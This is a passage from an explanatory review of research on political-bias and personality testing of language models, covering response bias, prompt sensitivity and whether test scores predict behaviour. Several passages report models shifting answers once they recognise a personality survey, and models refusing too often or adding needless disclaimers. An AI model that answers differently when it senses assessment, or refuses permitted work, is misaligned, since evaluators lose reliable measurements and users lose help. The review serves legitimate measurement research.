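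The evidence is better for the Qwen models, which have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, because the researchers could match many more prompts. With reasoning on, the economic score shifted left by 0.33 points (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social score shifted by 0.20 on average, but one of the four models went the other way. The two modes also ran at different temperatures, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

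Reasoning also made the scores steadier. The spread of social scores across test versions typically shrank to 56% of its size without reasoning. But the scores centered on a somewhat different position, and the results don't show which position is correct. This matters for current chatbots because many of them reason before they answer.

The economic shift is also the opposite of the one Röttger and colleagues found, where free text moved answers to the right. The two studies used different models and prompts, and they also differed in the final step, where one team had GPT-4 judge the text and the other had the model pick an option after writing. No standard correction converts a multiple-choice score into a free-text one.

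### More training, on anything

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed only the test. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, also changed the settings that control how the model picks its words. They ran the PCT 2,693 times on four small models, with ten wordings and various settings. The settings, including temperature, mostly made no significant difference. The wording affected the economic score of all four models, but the social score of only one. On 8 Values, the wording affected most scores.

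They then fine-tuned the models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Four datasets were political and included news articles labelled by leaning and conversations between voters and chatbots. The other four were chosen to be neutral and included film reviews, maths problems and summaries of scientific papers.

Training on neutral text changed the scores at least as often as training on political text. Counting each model, task and axis separately, neutral text significantly changed the score in 26 of 32 cases and political text in 24. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, while summaries of political news moved it by 2.4.

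Kamal and colleagues conclude that the PCT may not be a valid measure of political bias in models, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. The comparison with people is loose, because fine-tuning alters the parameters that produce every answer, a much deeper change than giving someone a text to read.

The result still suggests that the score reflects more than political opinion, because it depends partly on general habits of answering, such as how readily a model agrees or picks an extreme option. It also suggests that any further training can disturb these habits. All four models were small and compressed, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effect could be weaker in a large commercial chatbot. But a company could change its chatbot's PCT score by updating it for reasons unrelated to politics, so an old score may not apply to the new version.

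### Other statements, other scores

The PCT was never a scientific instrument, and its makers have published little about how they chose and tested the statements. Some of the statements are loaded, and some are barely political, such as the one on whether astrology explains many things. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared the PCT with political questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. Together the two sources gave them 89 statements.

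The researchers used three versions of each statement: the original, a paraphrase and one from the opposite political side. They put each version to 11 models in ten ways, three times each, which produced 88,110 responses. A separate model labelled the responses as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers kept only high-confidence labels, which removed a third of the data.

Their measure is designed so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. For statements from each side they take

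bias = share of answers that agree − share that disagree

and the final score is (right bias − left bias) / 2, which runs from -1 for left to +1 for right. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%. Its left bias is 0.5, its right bias is -0.3, and its score is -0.4. A model that agrees with 90% of everything scores zero.

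By this measure, no model was clearly right-wing, and most of the assistants leaned left. GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, and its lean looked larger on the PCT statements than on the World Values Survey.

The models' left-right order also differed somewhat between the two sets of statements. Faulborn and colleagues report rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.60 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones. The 11 models form 55 pairs, so the model that scored further left on one set scored further right on the other in roughly 11 pairs on cultural issues and 8 on economic ones.

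For example, GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass Test statement that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a survey statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Plenty of people would agree with both, but a test that included only one of them would give a different result.

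Faulborn and colleagues also compared a forced rating from 1 to 5 with the average of the free-text prompts. In eight of the 11 models, the rating gave a substantially different level of bias, in no consistent direction. The assistants still scored on the left however they were asked. Base models were not stable in this way, and one version of Llama 2 looked moderately left-wing or strongly right-wing depending on the opening sentence.

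*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that the choice of questions had an even larger effect. It gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with 75 policy questions, and asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. The questionnaire answers showed the usual left lean, but the referendum votes were closest to the recommendations of Die Mitte and the FDP, two parties nearer the centre.

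Two of the nine models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, and about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals. This could be caution about change, as the paper suggests, or a habit of answering no. Either way, it makes a model appear closer to whichever parties oppose most proposals. Some models' votes also depended heavily on the language of the ballot. A Mistral model gave the same vote across languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

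### Left on some issues

A single score also hides differences between issues. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) distinguish political bias, a steady preference on particular policies, from a political worldview, which requires a consistent pattern across policies. They collected 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries and counted only the model answers that passed a series of checks.

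The answer had to stay the same when the researchers paraphrased the statement or swapped the order of the answer labels, and flip when they negated the statement or replaced it with its opposite. Over 30 tries, the share of positive answers also had to be reliably above 55% or below 45%.

Negation was the hardest check. Six students also answered 50 of the statements, and the researchers measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers, 0 for agreement no better than chance and -1 for opposite answers. On paraphrases, the students scored 0.90 and the best model, Llama 2 70B, scored 0.89. On negated statements, where a perfect score is -1, the students scored -0.69 and Llama only -0.36. The students contradicted themselves too, but the models did so far more often, sometimes agreeing with both a statement and its negation.

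On the answers that passed, the medium-sized and large models supported the environment, the welfare state and a liberal society. Most also favoured tougher law and order, usually a right-wing position, and they moderately favoured liberal economic policy. They had no clear stance on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview. Such a model would probably score left of centre on a general quiz, but a user who asked it only about policing might think it conservative. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

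### What survives the changes

Defenders of the tests can accept nearly all of this and still point out that the left lean usually remains. Formatting quirks should instead push different models in different directions, and reversing the options should cancel many of them. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the original GPT model was still firmly libertarian-left when its scores were averaged over both orders of the options. The larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested also stayed on that side when their scores were averaged over all 300 versions. Chen and colleagues found that rewording the instruction flipped some votes on real parliamentary motions but didn't change the overall pattern.

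Guessing can't explain the clustering either. If the 26 models Sakhawat and colleagues tested had answered at random, six or seven should have landed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but 25 did.

A habit of agreeing is a more serious rival explanation, and Ceron and colleagues tested it. In their data, left-wing and centrist parties agreed with more statements than right-wing parties did, so a model that always agreed would seem to lean left. They looked separately at the statements the models rejected. Because right-wing parties rejected more statements, the models should have looked more right-wing on these, but they still matched the left-wing parties best.

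This is the most convincing evidence that the lean is more than an artefact of the format. It is weaker evidence of the lean's exact size, because averaging removes only the errors caused by the parts of the test that the researcher varied. If every version uses the same 62 statements and forbids a neutral answer, the average will still contain any distortion those choices cause. An average over 14 languages also doesn't describe the answers a particular user would get in their own language.

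None of the average shifts from changing the language, or from writing or reasoning first, would move a model with a typical economic score of about -4 to the right of centre. A model scoring -1.5 could cross the centre much more easily. Small gaps between models are also hard to interpret. In the tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, GPT-5 scored -5.4 on economics and Claude 4 Sonnet scored -4.6, a gap no larger than the effect of changing the language in other models. The gap may be real under that team's prompts, but another format could reverse it.

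Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend local claims. They say researchers should report how a given model answered a given kind of question in the setting that matters, and show how much the answer changes with the prompt.

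## Do personality tests measure a trait of the model?

On most personality tests, chatbots score like calm, kind and well-organised people. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) gave the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, to three OpenAI models 20 times each. The table shows their average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 next to human averages, with the human standard deviation in brackets.

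| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5 scores about one and a half human standard deviations above the average person on conscientiousness and about one below on neuroticism. The three models have similar scores on most traits. *AI Psychometrics* (2024) also described the profiles of six English-language models as "surprisingly homogeneous".

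Psychologists treat a person's score as a sign of a trait, a lasting tendency that makes certain answers and behaviour more likely. Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot's score is a sign of anything similar.

### The case for taking the scores seriously

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues put 18 models through the kind of checks psychologists use for a new test. They gave each model two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, along with 11 tests of related things such as aggression, mood and creativity. They asked each item separately and took the most probable answer option as the model's answer.

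These checks need many respondents who differ. The researchers created them by putting a short self-description before each item. One described somebody who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. They combined 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of listing the answers to get 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together. For k items with an average correlation of r,

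alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81, and psychologists usually accept anything above 0.7. Longer scales can reach high values with weaker correlations. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, so an average correlation of only 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.87.

Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on the reliability measures. The base model of the same size was unreliable, with alphas between -0.55 and 0.67.

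To test validity, the researchers first checked whether the two inventories agreed. The average correlation between their scores for the same trait was 0.90 in the largest Flan-PaLM and in GPT-4o, and about zero in the Llama 2 base models. A trait's score on one inventory should also correlate more strongly with the same trait on the other inventory than with the other four traits. The researchers wanted an average gap of at least 0.40. GPT-4o reached 0.48, but GPT-3.5 reached only 0.28. Finally, they compared the scores with the 11 other tests. In the better models, as in people, simulated respondents who scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression, and those who scored high on openness rated themselves as more creative.

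The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), claims reliable and valid measurements only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

That limit matters because the differences between the 1,250 respondents came from the prompts. If a model rates a shelter worker as cooperative on both inventories, the two scores will correlate. This shows that the model can keep a character consistent and has picked up how human traits go together, but it doesn't show what the model is like without a character to play. When Sühr and colleagues left the descriptions out, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at higher temperatures. The answers varied too little for the researchers to run their main statistical checks.

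Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, tested models without assigning them characters. They made 2,500 versions of the Big Five Inventory by combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two answer orders. GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across these versions, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. Only 77 versions (3.08%) gave clearly unusual profiles, nearly all of them in Arabic or Chinese with numbered answers in descending order. They also repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found no significant change, although OpenAI updated the model during that time.

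This is good evidence that the scores aren't random. But the comparison with people is too generous, because it sets the variation between different people on one test against the variation in GPT-3.5's own scores. A single person's scores should hardly move when the answer labels change from letters to numbers. A spread of 0.3 is also wider than the gaps in openness, agreeableness and neuroticism between the three OpenAI models in the table. Huang and colleagues tested only reliability, not validity.

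Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*. They gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, including clinical scales for anxiety and depression. They ran each questionnaire three times at several temperatures and measured how much each score varied relative to its average. For half of the models, the variation was moderate (up to 20%). Scores were very stable on the personality inventories but much less stable on the depression and anxiety scales, a difference psychologists also find in people. Alpha on the Big Five scales was between 0.75 and 0.89.

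Fedorinina and colleagues conclude that models have coherent and relatively stable profiles. But they varied only the temperature, so the result mostly shows that the same prompt gets the same answers. Almost all the models also scored high on neuroticism on one inventory, the Eysenck Personality Inventory, which is the reverse of what most other studies report. The choice of models and the Russian wording may explain part of this, but a trait shouldn't depend so heavily on which inventory measures it. The researchers write that the validity of such results remains uncertain, and they use "psychological profile" only as shorthand for a pattern of answers.

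### Four-letter types

Some researchers have given models the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator or imitations of it. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) reviews this work and finds that models' types are reproducible but depend on context, and often lean towards socially desirable traits. In the reviews it cites, 39–76% of people got a different type when they retook the test, sometimes after only five weeks.

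For chatbots too, a small shift in score across a cut-off can change the type. In the table above, GPT-5 averages 3.10 on extraversion, with a standard deviation of 0.37 over the 20 runs. If a type test divided that scale at 3, and the scores followed a bell curve, GPT-5 would be labelled an extravert in about six runs out of ten and an introvert in the other four. A type with four letters changes even more often. If each letter stays the same 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole type stays the same only 66% of the time.

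### Agreeing with opposite statements

The case against the tests begins with a simple check. Somebody who agrees that they are extraverted should disagree that they are introverted. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five test that about a million people had taken online. They reversed the scores of the reverse-keyed items, so that a high number always meant more of the trait, and then calculated

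agree bias = average of the ordinary items − average of the reverse-keyed items

A consistent respondent scores about zero, since both kinds of item should indicate the same level of the trait. One who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 about 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but still within the human range. The other two scored so far above the human average that chance is an unlikely explanation.

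A bias of 1.5 points on a five-point scale is large enough that GPT-3.5 would appear much more extraverted on a test of statements about being outgoing than on a test of statements about being shy.

Sühr and colleagues then checked whether the models' answers had the five-group structure that gives the Big Five its name. When psychologists analyse many people's answers, the items fall into five groups, one for each trait. Items within a group rise and fall together, except that reverse-keyed items move in the opposite direction. The team gave each model the BFI-2, an updated 60-item Big Five inventory, with 100 different self-descriptions. None of the models produced five clean groups. GPT-4 partly separated the ordinary items from the reversed ones, and the other two hardly did.

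They also measured how well the expected structure fits the answers, using an index on which 0.95 or more is acceptable. With each trait divided into three narrower parts, as the designers of the BFI-2 intended, people's answers scored 0.90 and GPT-4's scored 0.50 to 0.55, both below the threshold. When the designers added a term for people's tendency to agree with statements, the fit for people became acceptable or very nearly so. For the models, the same calculation never reached a solution.

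A hundred questionnaires is a small sample for analysing 60 items, and some blurring would be likely even with human answers. The models are also from 2023. Still, the experiment shows why a high alpha can mislead. In one set-up, Llama 2 had an alpha of 0.94, which looks excellent, but its fit to the simplest structure, with one trait behind each scale, was only 0.49. Alpha measures a test's reliability only if the items on a scale share the cause the test assumes. Otherwise, a high alpha means only that the answers tend to move together.

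These results conflict with those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who also used self-descriptions. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the 300-item inventory may work better than the 60-item one, or that PaLM models may simulate a range of people better. Either way, a finding that one test is valid for one model doesn't carry over to other tests or models.

### Putting on a good face

People often give answers that make them look good, especially when they know that somebody is assessing their character. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a similar pattern in models by changing how many questions appeared in one prompt. They used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and started a new session for every batch. These are GPT-4's average scores:

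| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the direction that people prefer, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. All the models the team tested shifted this way. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 2 by 0.18 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 3 by 0.98.

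The researchers think the models respond to signs of a personality test. After seeing five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify their source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. This context can produce the effect even when there are no earlier answers to influence later ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4 a single question and told it that this was part of a Big Five survey, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five questions together.

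GPT-4's tendency to agree with items explains some of the shift. Reversing every item reduced the shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Because some of it remained, GPT-4 must also have been responding to what the items described. Paraphrasing the questions or changing their order made little difference.

This affects how to read some of the favourable evidence. Huang and colleagues always showed between 17 and 27 items at once, so none of their 2,500 versions included the condition in which GPT-4's scores were close to the middle of the scale. Fedorinina and colleagues put a whole questionnaire into each prompt. The Eysenck inventory in that Russian study has a "lie scale", which counts answers that are too good to be true, and 18 of the 22 models scored high on it.

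These results don't show which of GPT-4's two profiles is the real one. An agreeableness score of 4.41 may be as repeatable as one of 3.64. But the number of questions in a prompt has nothing to do with agreeableness, so it shouldn't change a measure of a lasting trait by a full standard deviation.

### Do the models differ from each other?

*LLMs Aren't Human*, a position paper by Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (March 2026), lists six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait. A trait should distinguish individuals, which is what personality tests are for. It should also come from something internal, last over time, hold across situations, influence behaviour and usefully describe the person who has it. After reviewing the research, they conclude that models' test scores do not fully meet any of the six.

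The paper finds too few good studies to judge stability over time, and it calls the findings on behaviour mixed. Its objection to the descriptions is easier to accept. "I leave my belongings around" means nothing for a system without belongings, so an answer to it can't report the system's habits.

The team then ran a much larger follow-up experiment, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026). They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories could sensibly describe a language model, and found that only adapted versions could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

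Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits also had correlations of at least 0.92 with each other, so a model that scored higher on one almost always scored higher on the other three. In people, these traits are largely separate. Comparisons between base models and their instruction-trained versions suggested that post-training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. A single tendency to give desirable answers could therefore explain much of the overlap, although the correlations alone don't prove this.

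The test barely distinguished the 244 models. The usual complaint about items on belongings and parties can't explain this result, because the team had adapted the items. All assistants could still share a personality, since a trait that every model has to the same degree would produce no differences. But the test is of little use for choosing between models.

### Separating the trait from the habit

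Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how much of the remaining difference between models reflects traits. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-trained models. Ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, and the rest were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They presented each item in a new chat at temperature zero, without assigning the model a character, and treated each model as one respondent. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

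They start from a model of how any respondent arrives at an answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is the respondent's tendency to choose higher or lower numbers whatever the item says, and the error covers everything else.

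Take neuroticism. "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. An anxious respondent gives the forward item a high number and the reverse-keyed item a low one, so the trait pushes the two answers apart. A respondent who simply likes high numbers gives both a high number. Averaged over many items, the errors roughly cancel out, which leaves

forward mean = θ + b

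reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs, and the bias enters both with the same sign. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means across respondents is therefore

covariance = variance of b − variance of θ

The correlation between forward and reverse means is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high forward mean have a low reverse mean. It is positive when they differ mainly in response bias, because the two means then rise and fall together.

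In people, the correlation was negative for all five traits, from -0.69 for agreeableness to -0.82 for neuroticism. Across the 56 models, it was positive for all five, from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. The correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without the five models that had given the same number to every item.

The correlation ρ also shows how much of the variation comes from response bias:

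share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. For neuroticism, ρ was +0.68 among the models, which gives a share of 84%, and -0.82 among people, which gives 9%. These percentages are shares of the differences due to trait and bias combined, excluding random error.

### One model, three scores

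The two means also give an estimate for each model separately. Half the difference between them isolates the trait, and half their sum isolates the bias:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items for extraversion and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, slightly above the midpoint. Its response bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9, three times the trait estimate's distance from the midpoint.

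A test with only forward items would give a score of 4.2 and make the model look very outgoing. A test with only reverse-keyed items would convert 3.6 to 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and make it look rather shy. A test with equal numbers of both would give 3.3. The model's answers are the same in all three cases, so its apparent personality depends on which items the test includes.

Meyer and colleagues made such forward-only and reverse-only profiles for all 56 models and for the average person. The two profiles nearly matched for the average person and differed more for every model, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because averaging over thousands of people cancels out individual habits of agreeing and disagreeing. The shares of 81–90% and 9–16% don't have this problem, because they come from individual respondents, both human and model.

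### Why biased answers look reliable

The same equation explains the high reliability figures that many papers report. Once the researcher has turned the reverse-keyed scores around, two items with the same keying have a covariance of

variance of θ + variance of b

and two items with opposite keying have a covariance of

variance of θ − variance of b

If a test has only forward items, response bias raises the apparent consistency of every pair of items, just as a real trait would. On a balanced test, the bias raises consistency for about half the pairs and lowers it for the rest, so these effects mostly cancel and the remaining consistency comes almost entirely from the trait. The Political Compass Test is balanced in this way on its economic axis but not on its social one.

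To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, including both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a task, a question counts as reverse-keyed if the risky option is A instead of B. The 29 measures ranged from one-directional, with no items reversed, to balanced, with half reversed. Among models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items almost entirely predicted how consistent the answers looked, with a correlation of -0.95 between that proportion and the average correlation between items. Measures with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero, and one task had an alpha of -0.52. Among people, the same correlation was only -0.41, and their answers stayed consistent on balanced measures.

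The pattern remained when the researchers asked the questions in one conversation, reversed the order of the options, or read probabilities instead of written answers. Trouble with negation doesn't explain it either. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which models can misread, but the Big Five results hardly changed when the researchers used only those without one.

Some of what Serapio-García and colleagues reported still holds. Between 40% and 60% of the IPIP-NEO's items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so a general habit of agreeing could not have produced alphas above 0.90 on it. Their simulated respondents did differ in something like traits, because the prompts described different people. But they measured how well a model plays many characters, while the other team measured how 56 models differ when they aren't assigned a character. A model could play characters very well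 and still have little personality of its own.

### How far the finding goes

The 81–90% figure is the share of the differences between models that is due to bias, not the share of any one model's answers. It doesn't show that models have no dispositions. Suppose all 56 models had an agreeableness of 4.2 and differed only in how readily they choose high numbers. The correlation between forward and reverse means would then be close to +1 and the share due to bias close to 100%, even though every model would have a strong and steady tendency to give agreeable answers.

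This also explains how the result fits with the findings on social desirability. A push towards desirable answers raises agreeableness scores and lowers neuroticism scores, so in this equation it counts as part of θ. If post-training pushes all assistants in the same direction, it changes their average profile and adds little to the differences between them.

In the actual data, however, the models' trait estimates were mostly close to the midpoint of 3. Meyer and colleagues asked one question at a time, and when Salecha and colleagues did the same, GPT-4 also scored near the middle on most traits. The flattering profile in other studies therefore seems to depend partly on showing many questions together. A score near 3 may reflect a moderate tendency, or the model may be answering neutrally because an item, such as one about liking parties, doesn't apply to it.

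Within one questionnaire, each model's response bias was stable in direction and size, so it is a consistent tendency rather than just noise, though not the trait the test is meant to measure. Some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones. A tendency to please users would probably have pushed them all towards agreement, as happened in the three older models that Sühr and colleagues tested. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open. More capable models showed less bias, but still some.

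Whether base models show the same pattern is unknown, and ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions about that group. Meyer and colleagues also warn against "prematurely concluding" that models lack dispositions, since tests designed for people may miss the ones they have. Some researchers have started to write questions about chatbots' own behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as refusing too often and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Their answers formed five reliable groups, but what the models reported still differed from how they behaved.

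## Do test scores predict how a chatbot behaves?

A questionnaire score is useful in practice if it predicts how a chatbot will act elsewhere. A company that wants a cautious chatbot could then pick the one with the most cautious answers, instead of testing each candidate on hundreds of conversations.

Personality tests predict human behaviour only modestly well. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceeds 0.20, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Questions about what someone intends to do in a particular situation predict behaviour much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. A questionnaire could therefore predict a chatbot's behaviour weakly and still do as well as personality tests do in people.

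### A questionnaire about chatbots' habits

When a chatbot's Big Five scores fail to predict its behaviour, the reason may be that human traits don't describe how chatbots differ. Contreras instead used 300 items about chatbots' own tendencies, such as hedging and agreeing with the user. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

The five resulting scales were verbosity, deference, responsiveness, guardedness and boldness. Verbosity here covers disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, and deference means keeping to the request and withholding judgment. All five scales had alphas of at least 0.93.

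To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave the models a chance to show these habits. He collected five replies to each request from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all of them except those from its own developer's models. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about the 25 models.

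| Habit | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the ratings lowers every correlation with them. The highest value that self-report could reach is

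ceiling = √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the ratings)

which is between 0.55 and 0.78 here, far above the average of 0.09. The confidence interval for that average runs from -0.07 to 0.18. A link about as weak as the usual human one is still possible, but a moderate one is unlikely.

The mismatch between test scores and behavior is clearest for guardedness. People's ratings were most reliable on this scale, so they saw consistent differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' own answers didn't reflect those differences. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it well above average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it far below average, while people rated it slightly above.

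Verbosity is a partial exception, since its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the ceiling for that scale. But the confidence interval runs from -0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming such a correlation would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The results depend on only 20 requests, and the questionnaire's format may explain part of its failure to predict behavior. Contreras wrote some items as short scenarios with four possible reactions. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on direct questions about the same habits (correlation of -0.07).

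### When another model is the judge

Researchers often use a language model to rate behaviour because human raters are slow and expensive. If Contreras had used only a model's ratings, the responsiveness scale would have looked well supported, with a correlation of 0.53. When people rated replies from the same set, the correlation was 0.18.

The model being tested and the model judging it are not independent, because developers train both on similar text and towards similar ideas of a good assistant. A model that describes itself as helpful and engaged may also write in a way that other models rate as helpful and engaged, whether or not people would agree. Checking that several judge models agree doesn't solve this, because it only reveals errors they don't share.

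Contreras checked whether the judges were simply rewarding long, heavily formatted or enthusiastic replies. Adjusting for these features did not weaken the link between self-reports and the judges' ratings. When rating verbosity, however, the judges seem to have relied heavily on length. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

One shared quality may not explain all three sets of responsiveness scores. If it did, and self-report, judges and people reflected it with strengths a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, the three correlations would be ab, bc and ac. Since b² can't exceed 1, ac would have to be at least ab × bc, which is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation between self-report and people's ratings is 0.18, which suggests that self-report and the judges share something that people's ratings lack. With only 25 models, though,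 the shortfall could be chance.

### Replies to ordinary questions

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used no judges. They took 104 real questions that people had asked chatbots, advice columns or Reddit, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires about themselves. Their ratings and questionnaire answers linked many of the replies to a Big Five trait or to a value such as benevolence or power.

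The team then calculated how likely eight open models were to produce each reply. A model's score for a trait is the average log-probability of the replies linked to that trait, averaged first within each question and then across questions. The team used these scores to rank the traits and values of each model, and compared this ranking with the one from questionnaires.

Chatbots' scores on long and short questionnaires about the same subject mostly agreed, with average rank correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for the Big Five. Their questionnaire scores agreed much less with how likely they were to give particular replies, at only about 0.3 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for the Big Five. In people, the replies were related to the traits, since volunteers' questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. This was also true of volunteers whose data the researchers had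 not used to link replies to traits.

Song and colleagues think the questionnaires give similar results partly because it is obvious what their items measure. For example, an item about having a forgiving nature is clearly about agreeableness. Models could usually tell which trait or value a questionnaire item measured, but they were very poor at telling this from the everyday questions and replies.

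The researchers then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious, for example replacing "is talkative" with a description of somebody who keeps conversations going. After this change, the five traits explained 24% of the variation in answers to the Big Five questionnaire, down from 49%. In the values questionnaire, the share explained fell less, from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. A model that recognises an item's theme can answer consistently without showing the same tendency elsewhere.

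The method measures how models rank prepared replies, and a model might write something quite different on its own. The prepared replies were at least plausible. When the team mixed the five prepared replies with ten the model had written, the best prepared one typically ranked fourth out of 15.

### Decisions in psychological tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' questionnaire scores with their behavior on tasks that psychologists use on people. In one task, the model is told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, then chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed.

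Across 12 models, about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

The design made it hard to find a link. Within each model, the differences in scores came from varying the temperature and general instructions, and from repeating runs. A model with a perfectly steady personality would get the same scores every time, leaving no variation to correlate with its behaviour.

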